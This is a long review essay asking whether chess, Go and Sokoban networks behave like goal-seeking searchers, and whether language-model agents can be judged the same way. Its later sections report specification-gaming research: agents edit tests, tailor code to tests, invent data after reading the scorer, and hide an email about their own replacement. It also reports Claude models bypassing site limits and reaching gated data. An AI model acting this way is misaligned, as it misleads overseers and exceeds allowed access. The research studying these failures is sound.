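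In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to copy Stockfish's best moves and removed certain kinds of position from the training data, such as those with three white queens. The network could choose illegal moves, so the researchers could test its grasp of the rules separately from its judgement.

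On boards with up to 15 white knights, which no normal game would produce, 90% of the network's moves were still legal. But only 2% matched Stockfish's first choice, compared with 56% in ordinary positions, and only 14% were among Stockfish's top ten.

Mészáros and colleagues also entered the network in tournaments against Stockfish at its five lowest skill levels. The network came third of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960, where its rating relative to the Stockfish versions was about 240 points lower. All the Stockfish versions search, so shuffling the pieces should affect them much less. Against opponents on Lichess, the network's ratings were nearly the same in both games, 1,550 and 1,571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest this is because people also rely on familiar patterns and memorised openings, so they too play worse when the pieces are shuffled.

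The network came last in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. It won 76 of its 250 games as Black, although its training had never included that goal. Mészáros and colleagues observed that it played as if capturing pieces were valuable. Captures are usually valuable in standard chess, and Black needs them to win in Horde.

Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde either, because its code is written for games in which both sides have a king. The tournament used Fairy-Stockfish, a version that includes the rules and goals of many variants. Programmers can give a search engine a new goal by editing its code, but a trained policy has to be retrained unless the moves it already favors happen to serve the new goal.

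Search doesn't always solve the problem of unfamiliar positions. Hamrick and colleagues trained MuZero on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in Minipacman, a simplified Pac-Man, and tested it on new ones. When MuZero searched with its learned model, scores rose very slightly up to 125 simulations and then dropped sharply. Searching with an exact simulator helped somewhat more, especially for agents trained on few mazes, but the agents still scored far below one trained on the new mazes.

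MuZero's search depends on trained networks at every step, and they can all fail together. Guei and colleagues tested its learned model on positions from the earliest training games, which are unlike anything the finished program plays. The pictures decoded from the model's hidden states were less accurate for these positions than for recent ones, and showed blurred stones where there should have been none.

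### Which of the five predictions still hold?

People can forecast an amortised policy's results in familiar positions much as they would a search-based agent's. The transformer's record against people is a reasonable guide to its next game against a person. People still need to allow for its failures to finish won games, which someone who knew only that the program was trying to win would not expect. Forecasts are much less reliable in unfamiliar positions, because a drop of 500 points turns a clear favourite into a clear underdog.

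A surprising move deserves less trust when the program doesn't search. Such a move should raise the forecast only if the program rarely blunders, and a policy that can't check its tactics is less likely to be that reliable. The evidence from the transformer is a few games that reviewers chose, so it doesn't show how often its surprising moves were bad. On the boards full of knights, though, an observer should assume that an odd move is a mistake.

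As the third prediction would suggest, the transformer did not favor faster wins over slower ones. The prediction also implies that this is harmless, but here the program sometimes failed to win because of it.

An amortised policy can repeat an exploit from training, as the Q\*bert network did, but it can't look for new ones during play. Opponents can still look for weaknesses in the policy. Ruoss and colleagues' transformer would always play the same move in the same position, so they added some randomness to its first five moves to stop people from repeating a winning game.

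An amortised policy has no search budget to increase, so the prediction about search budgets has no direct counterpart. More training and larger networks take its place, and they work well for familiar positions. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, going from 9 million to 270 million parameters added 274 points. But these improvements have to be made before the game, whereas a search-based agent can search for longer when it meets an unfamiliar position.

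In Conjecture's essay on the two kinds of optimiser, Millidge argues that a direct optimiser with enough computing power can behave in ways that differ arbitrarily from its past behaviour, while an amortised optimiser is limited by how well its training generalises. MuZero and KataGo are hybrids, so this limit also applies to them until their searches are large enough to override their networks. KataGo's search was usually not large enough to do this against the ring attack.

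## Do trained networks search inside themselves?

Leela Chess Zero's policy network plays strong chess without a search program, but training could have produced something like a search inside the network. If so, the controller model might fit the network better than the term "amortised policy" suggests, because the network would be working out some consequences of its moves when it chooses them. Its moves alone can't settle this, since a large enough store of patterns might produce the same ones. Researchers have therefore examined the calculations inside Leela's network and inside networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban.

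### Traces of a later move

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines a 15-layer version of Leela's policy network, a transformer that keeps a separate list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. Each layer updates the lists, partly by copying information from one square to another. After the last layer, the network scores each move using only the activations for the piece's starting and landing squares. Jenner and colleagues guessed that earlier layers might similarly represent future moves in the activations for those moves' starting and landing squares.

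"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tested whether Leela's network already uses information about the third move when it chooses the first, counting each player's turn as one move. The experiments drew on 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning line, and kept the about 22,500 that Leela's network solved but a smaller, weaker version did not. Simple pattern recognition is less likely to explain those solutions. In one puzzle, White puts a knight on g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4, which is the third move.

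One method, activation patching, replaces part of one calculation with the same part of another:

1. The researchers make a small change to the position, such as removing a piece. They pick a change that strongly affects Leela's preferred move but hardly affects the weaker network's.
2. They run Leela's network on both positions.
3. They run it on the original position again, but replace the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered position.
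4. They measure how much less probability the network now gives to the right move.

If the swap does a lot of damage, that square held information the network needed. Jenner and colleagues measured the damage in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the right move. In layer 10, swapping the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would take a probability of 50% down to 13%. For comparison, they took the most damaging of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands. The average drop there was 0.55, which would take 50% down to 37%.

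Next they looked for how this information reaches the first move. A transformer's attention heads copy information between squares, and each head has a weight for each of the 4,096 pairs of squares. In one head, the largest weight was often on the link from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero lowered the log odds much less.

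Other heads link squares that a particular piece can move between, such as squares a knight's move apart. In puzzles that continue past the third move, Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads matching the third move's piece from passing on information from the square where it lands. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces made little difference. The network therefore seems to compute which moves a piece could make from a square it has not yet reached.

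Finally, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a network's activations. The probe identified the third move's landing square in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights. A probe can show that information is present but not that the network uses it. Patching and ablation (switching a part off) show that the network uses something on that square without identifying what it is, so the three methods are much more convincing together than separately.

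Jenner and colleagues call this look-ahead rather than search, because they tested only one line of play and didn't check whether the network compares several. They selected difficult puzzles that the network had solved, so the results don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions. In 83% of these puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. The searchless transformer that learned from Stockfish has a similar design, so it may look ahead too.

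In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) looked for longer and alternative lines of play in the same network. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, but they were fainter the further ahead the move was, and the seventh seemed to be near the limit. There has to be some limit because a network with 15 layers does the same amount of calculation for every move, however difficult the position.

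Cruz then took 609 puzzles with two good first moves, where the network gave each move a probability of about one half. Disturbing the third move of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move, as expected if the network compares the two lines. But Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish real planning from sophisticated pattern matching. In both studies, the square of the opponent's reply had little direct effect when it was not also the square of one of the player's own moves. This is an important difference from AlphaZero's search, which depends heavily on finding the opponent's best replies. However, the replies in these puzzles may have been too obvious to need much calculation.

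### Solved halfway through, wrong at the end

Look-ahead that helps the network when it gets the right answer may not determine its answer in general. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined the same network's mistakes. They adapted the logit lens to read a move preference from each layer. For a given layer, they switched off everything the later layers would add and sent the result to the part of the network that produces move probabilities. This gives the move the network would play if its calculation stopped at that layer.

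These shortened networks played each other. The rating was 609 after the first layer, stayed near 1,000 through the middle layers, and reached 1,670 after the second-last layer and 2,268 for the full network. The top moves also changed from layer to layer in ways a chess player would recognise. In one puzzle with a forced mate in two, the top choices were queen moves and then captures in the early layers, and a check and then a quiet rook move in later ones. The correct knight sacrifice became the top choice only in the final output.

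In other puzzles, the right move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". They collected 8,648 of them, along with 23,601 similarly difficult puzzles that the network solved. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the solutions ended in checkmate, and about half of those were mates in two. Someone who knew that the network had learned to win and could look two moves ahead would have expected it to find the mates in two.

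The look-ahead still seemed to work on the forgotten puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on them, the third move's landing square was again unusually important. Setting the same attention weight to zero again lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Probes found the third move in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones.

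These results show that the information was present and had some effect, but not that it produced the correct answer at the intermediate layer. To test whether it did, Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had shown look-ahead and the right move still ranked first at the second-last layer. Cutting the one link from the third move to the first removed the right move from first place in 29.9% of them, and also cutting a similar link in another head raised this to 44.4%. Cutting all of the first head's other links instead did so in only 9.8%.

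Look-ahead therefore supports a good share of the intermediate solutions. Sandmann and colleagues treat these figures as minimums, because the information may also take other routes. Some of the remaining solutions could come from simpler heuristics, since earlier layers are biased toward aggressive moves and the solutions to these puzzles are mostly checks and captures.

### What did the value output know?

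The network's value output gives separate chances of a win, a draw and a loss. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, it gave a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the move the network chose. This makes it look as if the network had identified the right move but played another.

But to make the comparison, Sandmann and colleagues played each move and gave the network the new position, so the network ran its whole calculation again, one move closer to the win. Before either move, the value output gave on average a 21.6% chance of a win, 42.1% of a draw and 36.3% of a loss. After the right move, the chance of a win rose to 75.6%. Both outputs tended to miss the win when the network had to choose. The 97.0% measures how well the network could judge the two moves if something else tried them out first, as an external search does.

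### Making the network less cautious

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers were replacing sharp moves with safe ones. They scored moves for king safety and threats with the hand-written formulas from an old version of Stockfish, then compared the moves favoured at each layer. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while later layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

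To test whether this caution caused the mistakes, they looked for a direction in the network's activations that made it favour reducing the opponent's threats, then pushed the activations the opposite way at the second-last layer. They chose the strength of the push using a set of 10,000 puzzles. With this steering, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles outside that set.

On the set of 10,000, the same steering led the network to solve 519 more puzzles but fail 129 it had solved before, which raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.5%. With steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in which no layer had found the solution. Those puzzles had no earlier correct answer to restore, so the steering must do more than undo a late change of preference. It makes the network favor riskier moves, which helps on puzzles because many of their solutions are sacrifices.

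Another experiment better supports the idea that the last layer overrides a solution. Steering the network at an early layer towards attacking the opponent's king recovered 240 forgotten puzzles. In these puzzles, the network's move preferences stayed close to normal through the intermediate layers, and about three quarters of the right move's gain in log odds came in the last layer. The steering seems to have worked mainly by weakening the last layer's effect.

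Adding the last layer raises the network's rating by about 600 points, so the layer is not a defect. Caution is usually right in ordinary games, but in rare positions it conflicts with a forced win.

### Adding an external search

Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the preference for cautious moves came from the training objective rather than the network. Leela's policy learns to match the visit counts of a search, so they ran that search on the forgotten puzzles with the settings used in training. On average, it gave 93.1% of its visits to the right move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. The network would therefore have learned from the correct answer if these positions had come up in training, but most of them probably never did.

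They then ran Leela as a normal chess engine, guiding its search with either the full network's policy or the policy read from the second-to-last layer. Both versions used the full network's value output. A puzzle counted as solved if the engine played the right first move.

| Positions searched | Forgotten puzzles solved with the full policy | Forgotten puzzles solved with the second-last layer's policy |
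|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The search of one position scored 0% because it just plays the policy's top-ranked move, and the researchers chose puzzles where that move is wrong. A search of eight positions solved more than half. Once the search tries the right move, the value output usually rates the new position as good. KataGo's search could not rely on this against the ring attack, because its network misjudged nearly every position until just before the capture.

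The last layer's caution slows the search on forgotten puzzles but helps on the puzzles the network solves. On the solved puzzles, the second-last layer's policy found only 76.7% of the solutions without search, but 98.6% with a search of eight positions, so a small search provides most of the last layer's benefit.

### A Sokoban player that benefits from waiting

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible to finish. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning, without giving it a planning program or a model of the game. The network is recurrent, so it carries activations from one step to the next. Before each action, it runs through its three layers three times. The network solved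 99% of the test levels.

Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from modest amounts of data and make good use of extra time. To test whether the trained network used extra time well, they made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. It then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, despite receiving no new information. A simpler recurrent network did not improve. Extra time thus improved the trained network's results, much as more search is predicted to improve a search-based agent's.

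In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network of the same design and found a similar gain of 4.7% from six extra steps, with a slight drop beyond 16. The extra steps helped most on levels with long solutions. When the network needed extra steps to solve a level but didn't get them, it tended to push the first box onto a target about four steps too early, which could block the rest of the solution.

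Early in a level, the network also often walked in a circle back to where it started. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plan, as read by probes, changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times. When they retrained the network with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, it stood still more and circled less, but the total time it spent on the two stayed the same. This suggests that the network circles to delay moves it can't undo while it works on its plan.

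### Reading and changing the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count a trained network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained probes to read from the network whether the player would later step onto each square or push a box off it, and in which direction. The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

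The routes became more accurate when the network had extra time. They seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at once, and the network sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked. The evidence that the network evaluates plans is weaker than the evidence that it forms them, because it consists mostly of examples like these.

To test whether the plans control the actions, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Left alone, the network took the short route. They then changed its activations to mark the short route as unused and to point towards the start of the long one. The network then walked the long route in 90% to 99% of trials and pushed a box along the long route in 56% to 81%, depending on which layer they changed. Random changes of similar size produced the long route in at most 34% of trials.

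The plan controls this network's actions much more than look-ahead controls Leela's moves in the forgotten puzzles. But the network may not keep a plan that someone inserts. Bush and colleagues marked the short route as unused at every step, so the network had little chance to correct the plan. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped interfering in their 2024 study, the network usually formed a better plan and followed that instead.

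Having a plan is also different from searching. Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and a search as a process that produces several plans, evaluates them and picks the one with the highest value. Using probes, they predicted which way boxes would move up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. But they could not find where the network stored a value for each plan, if it did, and concluded with low confidence that it does not search in this sense.

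### Short routes without measuring length

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went on to work out much of how the network builds its plans. It stores them in what the researchers call path channels. Most of these are grids of activations that each stand for one direction of movement. A high number on a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. The network builds and chooses its routes as follows:

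- It starts short trails of high numbers at the boxes and the targets.
- Learned weights extend each trail one square at a time, usually in a straight line, until trails from a box and a target meet.
- Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a trail and erase it, so that another route can take its place.
- Where two trails would send a box in different directions, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

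When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the same information from the other 37 channels lowered the share by 10.5%. They found similar structures in four more networks they trained separately.

This understanding also let them fix a failure. The network had trained on 10×10 grids, and on much larger ones the trails faded before they met. Strengthening the weights that maintain the trails let the network solve some levels as large as 40×40, but strengthening them too much left it stuck on bad routes.

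The same analysis shows that the mechanism selects the route that connects first, which then suppresses the other. This is usually the shorter route, because trails grow at a limited speed. Each step in training carried a small penalty, so shorter solutions earned more reward. An observer who saw the network usually take the shorter route would naturally assume that it compares lengths, but the path channels don't record length.

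To separate the two explanations, Taufeeque and colleagues made a level with one route of 7 squares and another of 13. They started the network with both trails drawn to within two squares of the target. The longer route's signal was stronger on arrival, and the network took that route. When they left three squares to draw on the longer route and two on the shorter, it took the shorter one. This is a single artificial level, but the result is what their account of the mechanism predicts.

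Taufeeque and colleagues describe the network as a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues its own goal through internal reasoning. That goal may differ from the one its designers trained it on. The difference is harmless here because the route that connects first is nearly always the shortest. But someone who watched only ordinary levels could not tell the two goals apart, and would predict the wrong route in the one level where they lead to different routes.

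### From mechanism to forecast

AlphaZero's designers built its search to decide its moves and to aim at winning. But finding that a network has learned to look ahead by itself doesn't establish that the look-ahead decides what the network does, or that it ranks options by the training objective.

The best way to test whether look-ahead decides the action is to study cases where something else in the network favours a different action. Jenner and colleagues studied puzzles that Leela had solved, where look-ahead and the final choice necessarily agreed. The forgotten puzzles include roughly 2,000 mates in two that the network did not play, although someone who had seen only Jenner and colleagues' results could reasonably have forecast that it plays a mate in two when its look-ahead finds one.

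Testing which objective the look-ahead serves requires a situation where the training objective and a simpler substitute would lead to different actions, such as the level with the half-drawn routes. Such situations may be rare, and the researchers could construct this one only because they already understood how the network builds its plans. Without that understanding, a forecaster has to rely on the network's past behavior, which may not include any case where the two objectives differ in this way.

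## Can the same predictions be tested on agents that have no written objective?

Board games were a fair test of the controller model because the designers fixed the objective before play began, everybody knew the rules, every game had a clear end, ratings measured the players' skill, and most of the programs searched to choose a move. An agent built from a language model lacks most of these features. It carries out tasks by running programs, browsing the web or using other tools, and nobody has written down a single objective that all its behaviour serves.

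Suppose a programmer asks an agent with no written objective to fix a program that fails its automated tests, and the agent edits the tests so that the broken program passes. The agent found an exploit if its objective was to pass the tests, but made a mistake if its objective was a working program. An observer who doesn't know the objective can't check the prediction about exploits or the prediction that the agent is indifferent to whatever the objective omits. The programmer's request isn't enough to identify the objective, because the agent's behaviour also comes from training on many other tasks, with rewards that companies seldom publish.

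Predictions about these agents are also harder to test because their environments lack known rules. An observer can list a chess program's legal moves, but not all the actions open to an agent with access to a computer, and the consequences of those actions depend on software that nobody has fully described. So if the agent finds no exploit, the observer can't tell whether one was available to it. Surprising actions are also hard to judge, because there is no stronger engine to evaluate them as KataGo evaluates a Go move.

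It is hard to say whether an agent achieved its outcome when the task has no clear end. The repaired program may work at first and fail a month later, when a customer uses a feature that the tests didn't cover. If the agents' skill hasn't been measured, the prediction that the stronger one wins also becomes circular, like the excuse that KataGo loses only where it is incompetent.

The prediction about search budgets can only be tested on an agent that searches. Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and users can often set the length of that reasoning. But a model that reasons for longer doesn't necessarily compare more possible futures, so improvement with more reasoning is weaker evidence of search than AlphaZero's improvement with more simulations.

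Researchers can restore some of these features by building a small task with a scoring rule, a few options and a definite end, but they still can't write the agent's objective. AlphaZero's training and search both optimize for the result of the game, whereas a scoring rule in an experiment only determines how the researchers score the agent. The experiment has to test whether the agent is trying to score well.

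### An objective for every behaviour

One objection to the controller model is that it can't be tested when observers have to infer the objective from behaviour, because some objective can be found to fit any behaviour. Demski's *Selection vs Control* makes the related point that a controller with no stored objective may have no correct objective to measure.

Suppose the programmer's agent has so far had only two options, to repair a program or to leave it broken, and has always repaired it. If R is the reward that an objective assigns to each action, the record shows only that

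R(repair) ≥ R(leave)

Rewards of 0.8 and 0 satisfy this, and so do 1,000 and 999. This freedom in choosing rewards is harmless as long as the agent keeps facing the same choice, because every such objective allows it to keep repairing, but it becomes a problem when the agent gets a third option. In the table, a success is worth 1, minus 0.2 for the effort of a repair or 0.05 for editing the tests.

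| Action | Reward if the objective is a working program | Reward if the objective is passing the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the program broken | 0 | 0 |
| Repair the program | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Edit the tests | −0.05 | 0.95 |

The two objectives agree exactly on the original actions, repairing and leaving, so observing more choices between those actions would not help to tell the objectives apart. They lead to opposite choices when the agent can edit the tests.

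After seeing what an agent did, an observer can make up an objective that gives 1 to those actions and 0 to everything else. Ten choices between two options can produce 1,024 histories, and an observer can make up such an objective for any of them, so its fit to the actual history is no evidence for it. If the observer has to pick beforehand between two objectives that each dictate every choice, those objectives can fit at most two of the 1,024 histories.

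Behaviour also mixes up what an agent is trying to do with how well it does it. A common model of imperfect choice gives the probability of a repair as

P(repair) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(repair) − R(leave))))

where β measures how reliably the agent picks the option it prefers. This has the same shape as the Elo formula. If the agent repairs the program 90% of the time, β times the difference in reward must be about 2.2. The agent could have a reliability of 2.2 and a difference of 1, or a reliability of 0.22 and a difference of 10. The formula even allows an agent that prefers broken programs and usually fails to get them, with a reliability of −2.2 and a difference of −1. With a game program, earlier results help to measure reliability separately. Here, the observer has to estimate both quantities from the same choices.

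*Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) discusses a real dispute of this kind, over claims that Claude, Anthropic's language model, was silently sabotaging users' machine-learning projects. A hostile objective would explain a damaged project, but so would over-eager help or limited skill. Limited skill was possible because Anthropic had announced that it held back some of the newest model's abilities in AI research during training. People were especially suspicious because the company had earlier planned to make a model less effective at such work without telling users, a decision it later reversed. Asking the model doesn't resolve the question, because Breunig argues that a model's apology isn't evidence of anything.

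### Making an inferred objective testable

One remedy is to accept only simple objectives. This rules out the made-up objective above, because its description has to list everything the agent did. The forum post *Chess bots do not have goals* counts a system as goal-oriented only if its utility function has a simple description. "Trying to win" describes a chess program very well on the board and badly in the wider world, where the program ignores most of the things that would help it win. But simplicity can't distinguish the objective of writing a working program from that of passing tests, since both take only a few words to state.

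A second remedy is to infer the objective from some situations and test it in others where the candidate objectives predict different behaviour, as in the Sokoban level with the half-drawn routes. Unlike a chess program, a language model may recognise a test and behave differently. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) found that models only very rarely wrote that they might be in an evaluation, but they point out that a model could notice without writing it down, so the true rate of noticing may be higher.

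Observers should also write down their forecasts before the agent acts. Other people can then score the forecasts against what the agent does, even when nobody knows how to score the agent itself.

Suppose an agent has the chance to edit the tests in 100 new tasks. One observer infers that it wants to pass tests and predicts an 80% probability of an edit in each task. Another looks only at how often similar agents have edited tests and predicts 10%. The agent edits the tests in 30 tasks. Scored by average squared error, where lower is better, the first observer gets 0.46 and the second gets 0.25. A constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.21. In this case, inferring a goal led to worse predictions than using past frequencies. The ranking would have been reversed if the agent had edited the tests in 80 tasks, so the comparison can count for or against the inferred goal.

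### How far does the chess example reach?

In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that Deep Blue could behave as though it "wants to win" without any passion for chess. They mean that it overcame obstacles competently and kept pursuing one outcome, and they argue that capable AI systems in general can do the same without human feelings or aims. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity responding to their book, accepts that a clever AI bent on destroying humanity could do so. It questions the earlier step of reasoning about AI as though it had preferences.

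Yudkowsky and Soares's own account of Deep Blue includes a match in which the program's hand-written priorities predicted its play better than the goal of winning did. Kasparov beat an early version in 1996 and wrote that he had tried not to give the computer anything concrete to calculate towards, such as winning material or attacking the king. He thought that it drifted without a plan when it had no such target, and that knowing its priorities may have been his biggest advantage. A year later he lost to a stronger version. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that a deeper search made the priorities matter less, which would fit how AlphaZero's priors have less influence when it runs more simulations, but two matches against one player are little evidence either way.

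A commenter on *Chess bots do not have goals* defends a narrower claim. The commenter is on the staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, and worked on its essay *The Problem*, which uses the chess example. They describe the example as an existence proof against the views that AI will never surpass humans at cognitive tasks, or never pursue one goal through a long series of steps. They add that chess programs are safe because they have so few possible outputs that people can check them all in advance, and that the programs do pursue a goal. This claim is much easier to defend, but it leaves open how often capable systems outside games will behave this way.

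The post's author objects that many utility functions would look like "trying to win" in a program that can only make legal moves. Few of them would still look like it in the wider world, and training doesn't favour those few. Any part of the network that considered the world beyond the board would be wasted. The author observes that a chess program doesn't look for extra games to win or claim a win when its opponent makes an illegal move. The author also says that such programs don't bait weaker opponents into mistakes, but the Leela versions that give odds do. Leela's developers had to change its training and search to get that behaviour, which supports the author's main point that an objective applies only where training has made it apply.

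Training can give a language model an objective that covers its opponent as well as the board, if the model's outputs can reach that opponent. Suppose a model could send its opponent any message, and its training rewarded it only for winning. A message that persuaded people to resign would then earn as much reward as a checkmate, so training would reinforce it.

Millidge doubts that future systems will mostly resemble chess engines. In the essay for Conjecture, Millidge argues that with unlimited computing power, a direct optimiser would find the best solution to its problem, while an amortised one would learn a perfect description of its training data. A language model trained on the internet of 2022 and asked for a textbook from 2100 would produce what people in 2022 imagined such a book might contain. If harmful behaviour is rare in the data, more computing power should make an amortised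 system safer, and the main danger is that it generalises wrongly. Designers can influence such a system through their choice of data as well as through the reward.

This argument works best for systems that learn from a fixed collection of examples. A policy trained by reward generates its own examples, and training reinforces whatever scored well. The network that scored nearly a million points at Q\*bert was repeating behaviour from its training, but that behaviour exploited a bug. Staying close to the training data is therefore reassuring only if the behaviour in that data is acceptable. In the discussion that followed *Beren’s “Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation”*, a commentary on the essay, its author warned that an amortised policy may resemble a direct optimiser only in familiar situations.

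Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues that a trained policy does not aim at reward. Reward changes the network's parameters during training, and afterwards the policy doesn't need to represent it. Conjecture's essay connects this view with shard theory, which Turner helped to develop. Shard theory describes agents that repeat and generalise whatever earned reward in the past, so an observer would predict such an agent by asking which behaviours its training reinforced. The Sokoban network fits this description because it took whichever route connected first, even though its reward favoured the shorter one.

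One difficulty for Turner's view is that training might reinforce the habit of finding out how a task will be scored and then doing whatever scores well. A policy with that habit would pursue high scores in new situations, so an observer could predict it by its goal. On Turner's view, training can produce such a policy, but observers can't assume that it has just because the training used reward.

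The disagreement is less sharp because systems that combine both kinds of optimisation are likely. Millidge expects, with considerable uncertainty, that the first generally capable AI will be a mostly amortised hybrid, and notes that people are hybrids too. They act from habit when a task is familiar or they are distracted, and plan when a problem is new and they have the energy. Asking a language model to reason in writing may draw out a basic form of planning. A single pass through a network leaves little room for search, although Leela's network does some look-ahead. Each pass can use the text the model has already written, so a longer search could run across many passes.

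Someone replying to the same commentary uses hybrids to defend the controller model. The reply treats amortisation as one tool for steering towards outcomes, and cites MuZero as evidence that a system can plan even when all its parts are learned. But MuZero's designers decided when it searches, whereas people switch between habit and planning as the task requires. If language-model agents switch as people do, predicting one from its goal also requires knowing when it will plan.

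### Why do language-model agents cheat?

An agent that edits the tests instead of fixing the program may have compared its options and picked the one with the highest score, may be repeating behavior that training reinforced, or may have misread an unclear request. These explanations lead to different predictions about what the agent will do when the situation changes.

| Change | Goal-directed search | Learned habit | Ambiguous instructions |
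|---|---|---|---|
| The exploit no longer raises the score | The agent stops | It carries on | It carries on |
| A new kind of exploit appears | It finds and uses it | It usually misses it | It uses it only if it seems allowed |
| The instructions forbid the exploit | It carries on if the score matters more to it | It partly carries on | It stops |
| The agent has more time to reason | It exploits more | Little changes | It exploits less, if it works out what people meant |

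Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested several of these changes. They built eight settings in which a language model can score well by doing something its developers or users did not intend. All the leading models they tested did this at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. They also cite a 2025 study by Bondarenko and colleagues, which demonstrated the same tendency in a single, artificial chess setting. That study tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to reason at length before they answer.

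Their email setting comes closest to isolating a goal. The model decides which emails its user should read, and one of them recommends a replacement for the model itself or, in a second version, for the assistant in Slack, a messaging program. A general habit of hiding advertisements would not explain why a model hides only the email about its own replacement. But the researchers counted negative differences between the two versions as zero, so chance alone can produce a small positive rate.

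To study the effect of training, the researchers compared four pairs of open-weight models in which the second model had received further training by reward to improve its reasoning. In every pair, the second model exploited the settings more often than the first, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. The rewards had come largely from mathematics and coding problems, so this pattern is consistent with a habit carried over from training. It is also consistent with a gain in ability, because some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to exploit anything. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the increase came from exploits that training had rewarded and how much from a general style of reasoning.

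Extra reasoning had a smaller effect. All six models with adjustable reasoning exploited the settings more often at high effort than at low effort, but three of the differences were within the margin of error. This is only weak evidence for goal-directed search, and other results are evidence against it. The two Claude models had their highest rates, or tied for them, with no reasoning, which suggests that some exploits were closer to reflexes. Every model also had at least one setting where more reasoning meant fewer exploits. Unlike a chess program, which can use extra time only to look harder for a win, a language model may also use it to identify an exploit as unwanted.

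Changes to the instructions had very different effects in different settings. In a data-entry task, one of the files that should describe a job is empty, and the scoring program checks only the format of the answers. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program and then invented a summary of an article that did not exist. When the researchers told models to skip any task they couldn't solve, the rate of invention fell to 7% for Grok and below 3% for every other model. Many of the inventions therefore probably came from a belief that the model had to submit something. In a sales task, explicitly forbidding the exploit brought the rate close to zero.

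The behavior was harder to change in the coding tasks. One of the tests requires a wrong answer, so a model can pass them all only by writing code that gives that answer. Forbidding models to tailor their code to particular tests reduced the rate of tailoring only a little. Ambiguity can't explain much of the tailoring that remained, although the new rule conflicted with the request to pass every test, which was still in place. Either a strong habit or a strong preference for passing would fit this result.

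Agents have also exploited gaps outside such experiments. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting forms on real websites, reaching data behind a fee or an access token, and using link shorteners to avoid limits on a tool. Anthropic judged the real-world effects to be minimal. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the company attributed most of this behaviour to persistence, meaning that when a model couldn't finish a task as given, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping.

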